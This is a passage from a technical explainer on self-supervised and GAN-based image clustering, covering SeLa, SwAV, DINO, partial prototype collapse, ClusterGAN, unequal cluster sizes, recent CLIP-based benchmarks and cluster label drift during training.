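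In this state, where targets and predictions are both (0.5, 0.5), SeLa's cross-entropy loss is 0.69, compared with close to 0 when both are confident and agree. The state therefore doesn't minimise the loss, whereas mapping every input to a single point does minimise a k-means loss. But the gradient is zero when predictions equal their targets, so training doesn't move the network out of this state.

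SeLa's results also show that balance is not enough to produce good features. Asano and colleagues trained AlexNet, an early image network, on ImageNet, a standard set of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They then trained a linear classifier on its fourth-layer activations, using the true labels. The classifier was right 18.3 percent of the time when the network had learned only from its initial random labels, and 44.7 percent of the time when the method had recomputed the labels 80 times during training. A random labelling can be perfectly balanced, so the improvement comes from repeatedly fitting the labels to what the network has learned so far.

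SeLa labels the whole dataset at once. *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments* (Caron, Misra and colleagues, 2020) introduced SwAV, which applies the constraint within each batch. SwAV takes two crops of each image, computes a soft assignment for each crop, and trains the network to predict the assignment of one crop from the activation of the other. Three rounds of Sinkhorn–Knopp are enough, and matching 4,000 activations to 3,000 prototypes takes 35 milliseconds. A batch of 256 images can't be divided equally among 3,000 prototypes, so for small batches SwAV includes about 3,000 stored activations from recent batches when it computes the assignments.

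The starting scores in SwAV are $\exp(s/\varepsilon)$, where *s* measures how well an activation matches a prototype and $\varepsilon$ sets how smooth the result is. Halving $\varepsilon$ squares every score. In the example, this would change the four points' probabilities for cluster 1 to 0.89, 0.67, 0.33 and 0.11, closer to a hard split. Caron and colleagues kept $\varepsilon$ low because they found that a high value generally gave all the images the same activation and a uniform assignment, which is the case of identical rows. A linear classifier on SwAV's activations reached 75.3 percent on ImageNet, against 76.5 percent for a network of the same type trained on the true labels.

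### Centring and sharpening

*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) presents DINO, a method that replaces the rescaled matrix with two simpler operations. DINO uses two copies of a network, a student and a teacher. The student learns to match the teacher's output when the two see different crops of the same image. The loss updates only the student, and the teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. Both networks produce a score for each prototype and turn the scores into probabilities with a softmax. The softmax first divides the scores by a number called the temperature, so a lower temperature exaggerates the differences between them.

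The first operation, centring, takes each of the teacher's scores and subtracts its running average over recent batches. If the teacher gives every image the scores (5, 0), the average is also (5, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 0), which gives probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5. This prevents a cluster from dominating just because all the images score highly on it. Centring alone, however, pushes every image towards the same uniform output, which is also a collapse.

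The second operation, sharpening, gives the teacher a lower temperature than the student. DINO uses 0.1 for the student and 0.04 for the teacher early in training. When two scores differ by only 0.02, the student's probability for the higher one is 0.55 and the teacher's is 0.62. The target is further from uniform than the prediction, so training moves the student away from the uniform output. Exactly equal scores stay equal at any temperature, so sharpening has the same exception as Sinkhorn–Knopp.

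To test this account, Caron and colleagues split the loss into the entropy of the teacher's output and the KL divergence between teacher and student. The divergence fell to zero when they removed either centring or sharpening, which means that the output no longer depended on the image. The entropy went to 0 without centring, because a single output dominated, and to its maximum, ln *K* for *K* outputs, without sharpening, because the output was uniform. *The Common Stability Mechanism behind most Self-Supervised Learning Approaches* (2024) reports a similar result for a smaller version of ImageNet, where DINO without centring collapsed and the length of its average output grew rapidly.

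The two operations also depend on the slow teacher. When the teacher was a copy of the current student, the accuracy of nearest-neighbour classification, in which the most similar labelled images vote on the class, fell from 72.8 to 0.1 percent, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. SwAV, which has no separate teacher, reached 64.7 percent with the same type of network. With the slow teacher, replacing centring with Sinkhorn–Knopp made almost no difference (72.2 percent).

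In *On Partial Prototype Collapse in the DINO Family of Self-Supervised Methods*, Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues (2024) explain the similar scores by showing that a variant of centring that averages probabilities instead of raw scores is equivalent to one round of Sinkhorn–Knopp, except that it uses a running average where Sinkhorn–Knopp uses the current batch. In their experiments, the running average worked better, especially with small batches, probably because a single batch gives a noisy estimate for thousands of clusters. Later methods kept centring and sharpening. iBOT, as *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) describes, uses both and adds a second task, in which the student also has to match the teacher's output for individual patches of the image.

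### Partial prototype collapse

The equal-partition and centring methods control the average assignment, which depends on the prototypes as well as on the activations. Suppose 90 percent of the inputs have one activation and 10 percent have another, far away. A method with ten prototypes can put nine at the first activation and one at the second. Each input in the large group is then assigned to each of the nine with probability 1/9, so each of those prototypes has an average assignment of 0.9/9 = 0.1, the same as the tenth. The marginal entropy is 2.30 nats, the maximum, although there are only two clusters. Sharpening doesn't help, because identical prototypes always give identical scores. The problem does show up in the mutual information, which is only 0.33 nats.

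Govindarajan and colleagues call this partial prototype collapse and define it for prototypes of length 1. It has occurred, with degree *M* and distance $\varepsilon$ (unrelated to SwAV's), if the *K* prototypes can be divided into *M* groups, each with a representative $v_m$, such that

$$1 - v_m^\top c < \varepsilon$$

for every prototype *c* in the group. The *M* representatives are the unique prototypes. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.025, a prototype counts as a duplicate if it is within about 13 degrees of its representative.

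*Why Prototypes Collapse* (Arteaga, Aasan and colleagues, 2025) counted unique prototypes at this threshold in several trained networks. CARP compares assignments within random subsets of its prototypes. CAPI learns to predict the clusters of hidden image patches. DINOv2, a successor to DINO and iBOT, has one set of prototypes for whole images and another for patches.

| Method | Prototypes at the start | Unique after training | Share |
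|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 60,000 | 908 | 1.5% |
| DINOv2, whole images | 131,072 | 2,556 | 2.0% |
| CARP | 65,536 | 7,052 | 10.8% |
| iBOT | 8,192 | 3,057 | 37.3% |
| DINOv2, patches | 131,072 | 110,201 | 84.1% |
| CAPI | 16,384 | 16,383 | 99.99% |

The original DINOv2 prototypes were not public, so the two DINOv2 counts come from another group's reproduction. Counts also vary between networks trained with the same method. In a larger iBOT network, Govindarajan and colleagues found only 875 unique prototypes out of 8,192. They also found that prototypes with more duplicates tend to attract more of the data, as in the example with nine copies. Adding more prototypes did not produce more unique ones, so a researcher who asks for 60,000 clusters may still get fewer than 1,000.

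Their remedy, KoLeo-proto, penalises prototypes that are close together:

$$L_{KP} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log d_k$$

Here $d_k$ is the distance from prototype *k* to its nearest neighbour. A prototype adds 0.69 to the sum if its nearest neighbour is 0.5 away, and 4.61 if it is 0.01 away. With a weight of only 0.1, this term kept most of the prototypes distinct.

The benefits on ImageNet were small, and the larger of two iBOT networks did worse on other datasets. Its accuracy with one labelled image per class rose from 51.6 to 52.5 percent, and a linear classifier that used all the labels gained only 0.2 points, while average accuracy on other datasets fell from 87.3 to 86.6 percent. Two other methods tuned for learning from few labels had also lost accuracy on other datasets, and Govindarajan and colleagues suspect that the features that help with few labels are too specific to ImageNet.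 The smaller network improved on ImageNet without losing accuracy on other datasets (85.5 and 85.6 percent), so distinct prototypes don't always reduce accuracy there.

### Training the prototypes separately

A penalty on close prototypes doesn't explain why they move together. Arteaga and colleagues attribute this to joint optimisation, in which the same loss updates the encoder and the prototypes. Moving prototypes together can make the assignments easier to predict, which lowers the loss without improving the activations. In their training runs, two thirds of the prototypes had collapsed after only ten passes through the data. Once two prototypes coincide, they receive the same gradient and can't separate. The teacher's prototypes are averages of the student's, so they move together too.

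CAPI suggested the idea, because a separate clustering procedure updates the prototypes that produce its targets. But those prototypes weren't available, so the count of 16,383 is for the student's prototypes, which CAPI trains jointly with the encoder. Joint training therefore doesn't always cause collapse. It may do so only when the prototypes that make the predictions also determine the targets. DINOv2's patch prototypes also complicate the idea, since 84 percent of them stayed unique under joint training.

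Arteaga and colleagues also give a mathematical argument, which explains why updating the prototypes separately doesn't push distinct ones together. If the activations and soft assignments are fixed, the best position for each prototype is the weighted mean of its points, and two prototypes with different assignments will almost never have the same mean. But two prototypes in the same place with the same spread get assignments that are equal or differ only by a constant factor, so their means are equal and separate updates would not pull them apart either. The evidence that joint optimisation causes collapse comes mainly from experiments.

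In its main experiment, "Finding Concepts in Neural Networks by Clustering Their Activations" removes the prototypes from CARP's loss and treats them as the means of a Gaussian mixture. This model describes the data as a set of bell-shaped clouds, each with a mean, a spread and a weight. For each batch, the method computes the probability that each of the teacher's activations belongs to each cloud, and moves each mean towards the activations that belong to its cloud. Then it updates the encoder while keeping the prototypes fixed.

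The mixture also needs a safeguard against collapse. The method keeps running totals for each cloud and discounts the old totals with every batch, so that the prototypes can follow the changing activations. If each batch multiplied the old totals by 0.9, a cloud that got no points for 100 batches would keep only 0.003 percent of its total. With 65,536 clouds, most get almost nothing from any one batch. Arteaga and colleagues therefore discount a cloud's total only in proportion to the points it receives. Without this adjustment, the network collapsed and a linear classifier on its activations scored 0.1 percent.

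With it, all 65,536 prototypes stayed unique, even at a threshold that requires them to be at least 60 degrees apart. CAPI keeps only about 38 percent of its prototypes at that threshold. The effect on the activations was much smaller:

| Test (accuracy in percent) | CARP | CARP with separate prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, nearest neighbours, ResNet-50 | 67.7 | 69.1 |
| ImageNet, linear classifier, ResNet-50 | 75.3 | 75.3 |
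| ImageNet, nearest neighbours, small transformer | 73.6 | 74.1 |
| ImageNet, linear classifier, small transformer | 76.3 | 76.2 |
| Average over eight other datasets, ResNet-50 | 79.06 | 79.18 |
| iNaturalist, linear classifier, small transformer | 45.9 | 48.9 |

The clear gain is on iNaturalist, a set of about 437,000 photographs of 8,142 species, many with few images. Species with fewer than 20 images improved by 3.4 points, slightly more than the average. The linear classifiers on ImageNet did not improve, and transfer to other datasets did not improve meaningfully. Arteaga and colleagues tuned the linear classifiers only lightly and regard nearest neighbours as the more reliable measure.

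The same change harmed DINO, whose nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.9 to 27.8 percent after 100 passes. Switching from centring to Sinkhorn–Knopp, changing the teacher's temperature and cutting the number of prototypes to 2,048 brought accuracy back to 68.7 percent, slightly below the original DINO with its duplicate prototypes. On iNaturalist, with most of those settings carried over and no further tuning, accuracy dropped from 45.3 to 36.2 percent, while KoLeo-proto raised it to 49.0. With CARP, the change gave higher accuracy than KoLeo-proto, which lowered it slightly, to 45.3 percent. Both methods can learn distinct prototypes, but these improve the activations only if the rest of the training suits them.

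### When the true groups are unequal

Most of these safeguards favour clusters of equal size, but real groups are rarely equal. If 90 pictures of cats and 10 of dogs are split into two equal clusters, the best possible result is one cluster of 50 cats and another of 40 cats and 10 dogs, for a clustering accuracy of 60 percent. Ten clusters of 10 can separate the animals perfectly, but nine of them will contain cats because there are more cats. Treating each cluster as a concept would then give nine concepts for cats, and the differences between them might not matter to the network.

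Asano and colleagues tested SeLa on unequal data by removing a larger share of images from some CIFAR-10 classes than from others. Nearest-neighbour accuracy fell by 5.3 points, from 72.9 to 67.6 percent. It fell by 5.4 points for a network trained on the true labels, and by 4.0 points when k-means chose SeLa's labels instead of Sinkhorn–Knopp. They conclude that the method doesn't need equal classes. But they used 128 clusters for ten classes, so common classes could take several clusters each, and they measured the quality of the activations, not of the clusters.

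Assran, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) show in *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning* that several popular methods, including SwAV, have a built-in preference for features that divide the data into equal clusters, even where nobody stated this as an assumption. The preference helps on ImageNet, whose classes are about equally large, but can hurt on data with classes of unequal size. The researchers extended one method, Masked Siamese Networks (MSN), to aim for other distributions of cluster sizes. Aiming for a power law, in which a few clusters are large and many are small, gave better features on real-world data with unequal classes.

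On iNaturalist, Govindarajan and colleagues found no such clear advantage. With a linear classifier, the power-law version of MSN scored 41.8 percent, and the version that prefers equal clusters scored 43.8. After further training of the whole network on the labels, the power-law version was ahead, with 64.2 percent against 63.5. In the same tests, a version of DINO had only 1,380 unique prototypes for the 8,142 species, too few for each species to have its own cluster. Adding KoLeo-proto to iBOT raised its number of unique prototypes from 1,804 to 7,895 and its accuracy with a linear classifier from 50.1 to 51.1 percent.

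Duplicate prototypes make the effect of an equal-size rule harder to predict. In the example with nine copies, they let the method meet the rule without splitting the large group, so the clusters are less equal in practice than the rule suggests. Once a remedy removes the duplicates, the rule forces large groups to split. DEPICT's penalty also accepts any distribution in place of the uniform one, but a different distribution avoids the splitting only if it roughly matches the true group sizes. People who cluster data to discover its groups usually don't know those sizes beforehand.

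## How does a generative adversarial network learn clusters?

The methods in the previous sections start with real images and assign each one to a cluster. A generative adversarial network (GAN) can instead start with a randomly drawn cluster number and learn to produce an image for it. If each number comes to stand for one kind of image, another network can learn to recover the number from an image and then sort real images into clusters. The researcher sets the cluster sizes before training by choosing how often to draw each number.

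### The generator and the discriminator

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. A GAN consists of two networks. The generator $G$ takes a list of random numbers $z$, called a latent vector, and outputs an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the real data and not from the generator. Training adjusts them in opposite directions on the same quantity:

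$$\min_G \max_D\ \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over real images and $\mathbb{E}_z$ the average over latent vectors. The discriminator raises the total by giving real images high probabilities and generated ones low probabilities. The generator lowers the total by producing images to which the discriminator gives high probabilities. Each training round updates the discriminator one or more times, then the generator once.

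For a given generator, the best possible discriminator outputs $p_{\text{data}}(x)/(p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x))$, where $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_g$ measure how common an image is among the real and the generated ones. Suppose 3s make up 10 percent of the real digits but 30 percent of the generated digits, and the real and generated 3s look the same. The best discriminator gives a 3 a 0.10/0.40 = 0.25 probability of being real. It gives more than 0.5 to a digit that the generator produces too rarely, so the generator gains by producing that digit more often. When the two distributions are equal, the discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that training reaches this point if the networks are flexible enough and the discriminator reaches its best output at every step. But the proof assumes that training updates the generator's distribution directly, so its guarantee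 doesn't cover real training, which updates the network's weights.

### Mode collapse and cluster collapse

A generator often produces only some of the kinds of data it was trained on. This is called mode collapse. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes complete mode collapse as rare and partial mode collapse as common. In partial mode collapse, many of the generated images share the same colours or textures, or show the same dog from different angles.

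The tutorial suggests that the order of the two optimisations causes the problem. Suppose the discriminator currently gives 3s a 0.6 probability of being real and every other digit 0.5. If the discriminator stayed as it is, the generator would do best by turning every latent vector into a 3. The discriminator then learns to give 3s a low probability, and the generator does best by switching to another digit. In a toy experiment that the tutorial reproduces, the real data formed several separate clouds of points, and the generator kept switching between them, producing one cloud at a time. One remedy lets the discriminator compare each image with others in the batch to detect generated images that are unusually alike. Another computes the generator's update by accounting for how the discriminator would change over its next several updates, and ten or fewer were enough to reduce the problem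 noticeably.

In mode collapse, the generator produces too little variety, and in cluster collapse, the images are assigned to too few clusters. Either can happen without the other. For example, a GAN with ten cluster numbers might draw only 1s, with a different slant for each cluster number. Its clusters would be distinct and equally large, but the other nine digits would be missing. Another GAN might draw all ten digits correctly, while the network that sorts the images puts them all in one cluster.

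### Why a Gaussian latent space holds no clusters

Most GANs draw each entry of the latent vector from a standard normal (Gaussian) distribution. Different latent vectors give different images, so one could try to cluster real images by finding the latent vector behind each one and clustering those vectors. To find an image's latent vector, one starts from a random vector and adjusts it until the generator's output matches the image.

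A successful inversion only recovers the distribution from which the researcher drew the latent vectors. If the generator reproduces the real data and the search finds the right vectors, the vectors together form a single round cloud, densest in the middle, with no gaps. Suppose the latent vector is one number, and the generator draws a 3 when the number is below 0.5 and an 8 when it is above. The number determines the digit exactly, but k-means with two clusters splits a standard normal distribution at 0 because the distribution is symmetric. It therefore groups the images with numbers between 0 and 0.5, which are 19 percent of all images, with the 8s although they show 3s.

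In *ClusterGAN*, Mukherjee, Asnani and colleagues (2018) tested this on artificial data with ten groups of points in 100 dimensions. They trained one GAN on Gaussian latent vectors with ten entries, then searched for the latent vectors that would produce the data. Clustering these vectors gave an accuracy of 0.73. Another GAN used one-hot latent vectors, which are all zeros except for a single 1, so only ten different vectors were possible. Its generator was much simpler, just a single matrix multiplication, but its accuracy was 1.0. The Gaussian version therefore did worse because of its latent space, not because its generator was too weak.

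On MNIST, latent vectors drawn from a Gaussian, a uniform distribution, or even a mixture of several Gaussians also gave no visible clusters. Mukherjee and colleagues cite an earlier observation that the Gaussians in such mixtures tend to crowd together and become redundant, like the duplicate prototypes in the previous section.

### InfoGAN's code

Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*, divided the generator's input into ordinary noise $z$ and a code $c$. For MNIST, the code had a categorical part with ten equally likely values and two continuous parts, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Supplying a code isn't enough, because the generator can ignore it and produce the same mix of images for every value. InfoGAN therefore rewards mutual information between the code and the generated image:

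$$I(c;\,G(z,c)) = H(c) - H(c \mid G(z,c))$$

The methods in the previous section also maximise mutual information, between clusters and inputs. Here, the researcher samples the codes, so $H(c)$ stays at its maximum of 2.30 nats for the categorical part. Only the second term, the uncertainty about the code that remains once the image is known, can change.

Computing that term exactly would require the true probability of each code given an image, which nobody can calculate for a neural network. Chen and colleagues train an extra network $Q$ to estimate it, which gives a lower bound:

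$$L_I = \mathbb{E}[\log Q(c \mid x)] + H(c) \le I(c;\,G(z,c))$$

If $Q$ always gives the correct code a probability of 0.9, the bound is 2.30 + ln 0.9 = 2.20 nats. If it gives every code a probability of 0.1, as in random guessing, the bound is 0. The full method adds $-\lambda L_I$ to the GAN objective, and a weight of $\lambda$ = 1 works for discrete codes. $Q$ shares most of its layers with the discriminator, so it adds little computation.

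On MNIST, the bound on mutual information quickly reached its maximum of 2.30. Chen and colleagues also trained an ordinary GAN with the same extra network but without the reward, and found little mutual information between its code and its images. In InfoGAN, changing the categorical code usually changed the digit, while the two continuous codes controlled its slant and width. Although training used no labels, matching each of the ten code values to a digit gave a classifier with a 5 percent error rate on MNIST.

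As in the previous section, a maximal score doesn't show that the groups are sensible, because a generator that used the ten values for ten different slants would also reach 2.30.

### ClusterGAN's latent vector and loss

ClusterGAN uses a similar code, but its latent space is designed for clustering. Its latent vector $z = (z_n, z_c)$ has two parts. The first, $z_n$, is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of only 0.10. The second, $z_c$, is a one-hot vector with an entry for each of the $K$ clusters, which are equally likely. For MNIST, $z_n$ has 30 entries and $z_c$ has 10.

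The small standard deviation of the noise keeps the clusters apart. Two noise vectors with 30 entries have an average squared distance of 2 × 30 × 0.10² = 0.6, and two different one-hot vectors have a squared distance of 2. Latent vectors with the same code are therefore typically about 0.77 apart, and those with different codes about 1.61. With a standard deviation of 1, these distances would be 7.75 and 7.87, so the code would barely affect how far apart the vectors are.

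Even without an additional loss, each code came to produce mainly one digit on MNIST. Mukherjee and colleagues classified generated images with a separate digit classifier, which had a test accuracy of 99.2 percent, and its output matched the digit associated with the code 97 percent of the time. To cluster real images with this simpler GAN, they ran the search for the latent vector once from each of the ten codes, adjusting only the noise part. This takes thousands of steps for every image.

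The complete method replaces the search with an encoder $E$, a network that takes an image and outputs an estimate $(\hat z_n, \hat z_c)$ of its latent vector. Training uses a combined loss:

$$\min_{G,E}\max_D\ \mathbb{E}_x[q(D(x))] + \mathbb{E}_z[q(1-D(G(z)))] + \beta_n\,\mathbb{E}_z\lVert z_n - \hat z_n\rVert^2 + \beta_c\,\mathbb{E}_z H(z_c, \hat z_c)$$

The first two terms are the GAN objective, where $q$ is the logarithm in the original version. Mukherjee and colleagues use a variant, the Wasserstein GAN, in which $q(x) = x$ and the discriminator outputs a score instead of a probability. In the last two terms, the encoder's input is the generated image $G(z)$. The third term penalises errors in recovering the noise. The fourth is the cross-entropy between the true code and the encoder's probabilities, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the encoder gives the correct code.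 On MNIST, both weights $\beta_n$ and $\beta_c$ were 10. On FashionMNIST, $\beta_n$ was 0, so the encoder had to recover only the code.

The last term discourages merged clusters. Suppose codes 4 and 7 produce the same images of 9s. The encoder can at best give each of the two codes a probability of 0.5, so the cross-entropy for these images is ln 2 = 0.69. The other eight codes can have a cross-entropy near 0. After averaging over all ten codes and multiplying by 10, the merger adds about 1.4 to the loss, which the generator can remove by making the images of the two codes distinguishable. Uniform sampling also keeps every code in use, because each code produces a tenth of the generated images. Equal partition achieves a similar balance by constraining the assignments of real images.

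### Why recovered codes may not cover the real data

Both recovery terms depend only on generated images. The GAN that generates only 1s, in ten slants, satisfies them perfectly because each slant identifies its code. Only the discriminator penalises the missing digits, and this penalty often fails to prevent mode collapse. The encoder also never receives a real image during training, so if the generator never produces a 7, nothing in the loss determines where the encoder puts a real 7.

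Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether the generator could reproduce real images by passing test images through the encoder and then the generator. On MNIST, the mean squared distance between the originals and the results was 0.038, which suggests that the generator could reproduce most of the real digits. But they ran this test after training, and the loss doesn't guarantee that the generator can reproduce real images.

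CatGAN, an earlier method described in *Deep Clustering: A Comprehensive Survey* (Ren, Pu and colleagues, 2022), puts the clusters in the discriminator instead. The discriminator learns to assign each real image to one of *k* categories and to give uncertain predictions for generated images, so the real data shape the clusters directly. The survey also lists a different method, also called ClusterGAN, that has no discrete codes. The self-conditioned GAN, covered in the next section, takes its cluster numbers from the discriminator's activations during training.

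### ClusterGAN's results

Mukherjee and colleagues compared their method with other GAN-based clustering methods and with agglomerative clustering on the raw data. They used images and RNA measurements from 73,233 cells of eight types.

| Method (accuracy) | MNIST | FashionMNIST | Cell types |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClusterGAN | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Same latent vector, search instead of encoder | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
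| InfoGAN | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| K-means on the discriminator's activations | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Agglomerative clustering | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.63 |

The encoder made no difference on MNIST, where the discrete latent vector alone was enough, but it added 7 points on FashionMNIST and 16 on the cells. ClusterGAN's lead over InfoGAN on MNIST is doubtful. InfoGAN's own paper reports a 5 percent error rate, matching ClusterGAN's accuracy of 0.95, so the 0.89 that Mukherjee and colleagues report for InfoGAN may reflect how they trained or evaluated it.

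The discriminator's activations gave poor clusters on all three datasets. On MNIST, k-means did worse on them than on the autoencoder activations of Xie and colleagues. A discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones, which may not depend much on the differences between digits. Gan, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Learning the Precise Feature for Cluster Assignment*, found a related conflict. Their GAN also trains a network to recover a code from generated images, and merging that network with the discriminator lowered accuracy on MNIST and FashionMNIST by at least 10 percent.

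Every method in the comparison received the true number of clusters. When Mukherjee and colleagues varied this number on MNIST, ClusterGAN's accuracy was 0.72 with 7 clusters, 0.80 with 9, 0.95 with 10, 0.90 with 11 and 0.84 with 13. They conclude that too many clusters do less harm than too few. The difference is partly due to how accuracy is measured. Seven clusters can match at most seven of the ten digits, which limits accuracy to roughly 0.7, so ClusterGAN did about as well with 7 clusters as any method could.

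The scores also depend on labels, as DEC's did. For each method, Mukherjee and colleagues trained five models, sometimes changing one setting, and kept the one with the highest purity on a validation set. Purity is the share of images that belong to the most common class of their cluster. The reported scores come from separate test images, and the GAN baselines were selected the same way, so the comparison is reasonably fair. But someone with unlabelled data can't pick the best of five runs this way, and runs can differ a lot: Gan and colleagues found accuracies between 0.915 and 0.984 over ten runs of their own method on MNIST.

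### Which property the codes pick up

On CIFAR-10, ClusterGAN's codes followed the background. One code produced images with blue backgrounds, including planes, birds and ships, and another produced mostly white backgrounds. Mukherjee and colleagues explain that a model trained without labels learns whatever separates the images most easily. Average colour caused a similar problem for the methods Darlow and Storkey studied. A blue background may well be a concept, but it isn't one of the benchmark's classes.

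Gan and colleagues set the first pixel of every MNIST image at random to one of three brightness levels and asked for three clusters. Their GAN sorted the images by this single pixel, with a median accuracy of 1.0 over ten runs. Six other methods, including k-means and DEC, had accuracies near the one third expected from guessing. With ten clusters on ordinary MNIST, the same GAN had sorted the images by digit.

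Gan and colleagues explain that the generator has to reproduce the whole dataset from the codes and noise. If the three codes each covered several digits, an image's digit would still have to come from the noise. If the codes stand for the pixel's three levels, they match a property with exactly three values, and the noise can supply the rest. The number of codes can therefore influence which property the network finds. The result isn't fully reliable, since the worst of the ten runs had an accuracy of only 0.467. Gan and colleagues recommend using a small labelled set to check which property the GAN has found.

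Results on photographs were much weaker. On CIFAR-10, their median accuracy was 0.33, or 0.44 after they added the assumption that changes such as rotating an image or altering its brightness don't affect its category. They suggest that the generated images were too poor, and that photographs have many easily separated properties, such as style and hue, that compete with the type of object as a basis for clustering.

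### Unequal class sizes

Mishra, Jayendran and Prathosh (2020), in *Effect of The Latent Structure on Clustering with GANs*, give three requirements for a GAN's images to have the same clusters as the real data. First, the latent space must have as many separate regions as the data have clusters. Second, there must be a network that recovers the region from the image, because otherwise the generator could map two regions to the same images. Third, the share of latent vectors in each region must match the share of real data in the corresponding cluster. InfoGAN and ClusterGAN meet the first two requirements, but because they sample their codes uniformly, they meet the third only if the real clusters are equally large.

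When one class is larger than the other, two equally likely codes have to split the larger class, like the two equal clusters of cats and dogs in the previous section. If 70 percent of the images are 3s and 30 percent are 5s, the best possible accuracy is 80 percent. Mishra and colleagues tested this case and got 81 percent. When they drew the codes with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, accuracy rose to 98 percent.

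They repeated the comparison on several other datasets. The second column below shows the share of images in the largest class, which is the accuracy of putting every image in a single cluster.

| Data | Largest class | Equal codes | Matched codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 3s and 5s, 70:30 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| MNIST 3s and 5s, 90:10 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| MNIST, five unequal groups | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
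| FashionMNIST, five unequal groups | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 frogs and planes, 70:30 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 frogs and planes, 90:10 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Faces with black or other hair | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.81 |

Matching the codes helped in every case, but the gain was less impressive for the photographs. On frogs and planes at 90:10, even the matched version did worse than a single cluster would have, and on the faces it did only 5 points better than a single cluster. On balanced MNIST, where equal codes are already correct, the two versions scored 0.95 and 0.96. Gan and colleagues saw the same effect with a GAN that also draws its codes uniformly. Its accuracy on USPS digits kept rising as they removed images to make the classes more equal.

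A few labels can be enough to estimate the right proportions. Mishra and colleagues made the code probabilities adjustable and estimated them using labels for 1 percent of the data. For the digits split 70:30, they estimated 70.9 and 29.1 percent. For the faces, they estimated that 27.2 percent had black hair, while the true share was 23.9 percent.

The experiments with faces also show that the proportions assumed before training strongly affect which property the GAN uses to separate the images. With code probabilities of 0.239 and 0.761, it separated black hair from other hair. When Mishra and colleagues assumed 70:30 instead, it separated faces by whether the teeth were visible, and with three groups of 10, 30 and 60 percent, by the angle of the head. The dataset had no labels for teeth or head angle. A person can name all three properties, and the same photographs contain all of them.

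### What image clustering relies on now

Image clustering has since moved away from GANs. In *VLM4Cluster* (2026), Hu, Peng and colleagues compared 17 methods on 20 datasets, and none of the methods uses a GAN. They all work on the activations of a network that has already been trained at large scale, such as CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions. This is partly because Hu and colleagues left out many methods that need the raw images.

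Plain k-means on CLIP's activations was 73.5 percent accurate on CIFAR-10. The best method that used only images reached 93.3 percent, and the best that also used words reached 94.3 percent. Accuracy was much lower when the classes were finer or more numerous. On the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, k-means scored 40.6 percent and the best method 54.3 percent, and no method got above 26.3 percent on types of aircraft.

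*CLUBench* (Xiao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.6 percent on CIFAR-10 with k-means and another version of CLIP. DEC scored 30.1 percent when trained on the images themselves and 79.6 percent on the same CLIP activations, so its clustering phase did worse than k-means. Across 131 datasets, most of them tables of numbers, the deep clustering methods had no significant advantage over the best conventional ones. Specialised training still helps on some images, and one method trained on the CIFAR-10 images themselves reached 96.0 percent.

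Xiao and colleagues warn that such scores may partly reflect class information from the earlier training. K-means on CLIP's activations reached 99.0 percent on ImageNet-10, but CLIP probably learned many of these categories from its training captions, which often name the object in the picture. Captions aren't necessary for good clusters, though. *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* (2026) compared networks on photographs of birds and mammals using V-measure, which is equivalent to the version of NMI defined earlier. DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2 that learns from images without captions, scored 0.96 on the birds with agglomerative clustering, after t-SNE had reduced its activations to fewer dimensions. CLIP scored 0.71 with a similar procedure.

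## Why do cluster labels drift during training, and what does it cost?

ClusterGAN fixes its codes before training, so a code's meaning changes only if the generator starts generating something else for it. Methods that find their clusters in the data must recompute them as the features change, and the new clusters rarely match the old ones. Clusters can swap numbers because k-means numbers its clusters in an arbitrary order. Points can move from one cluster to another. Centroids can also go stale when the encoder changes but they stay where the activations used to be.

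Swapped numbers can look like a large change when almost nothing has moved. Suppose k-means sorts six images into {a, b, c} and {d, e, f}, and after more training into {d, e} and {a, b, c, f}:

| | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cluster number | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| New cluster number | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| New number after matching | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

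Comparing the numbers directly suggests that five of the six images have changed cluster. In fact only f has moved, and f is the one image whose number stayed the same. Finding this out requires matching each new cluster to an old one before comparing them. The cost of a matching is the number of points that the old clusters lose:

$$\sum_j |A_j \setminus B_{\rho(j)}|$$

Here $A_j$ is old cluster *j*, $B_{\rho(j)}$ is the new cluster matched to it, and the term is the number of points in the old cluster but not the new one. Keeping the numbers as they are gives a total of 3 + 2 = 5, and swapping them gives 0 + 1 = 1. Two clusters allow only two matchings, but 100 clusters allow about 10¹⁵⁸. The Hungarian algorithm finds the matching with the smallest total without trying them all. It is also used to find the best matching of clusters to true classes when computing clustering accuracy.

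NMI, which needs no matching, is 0.48 for the old and new clusters of the six images. If a cluster of 100 images splits in half, only one half can keep the cluster's number. Matching then counts the other 50 images as moved although they are still together, which NMI doesn't do.

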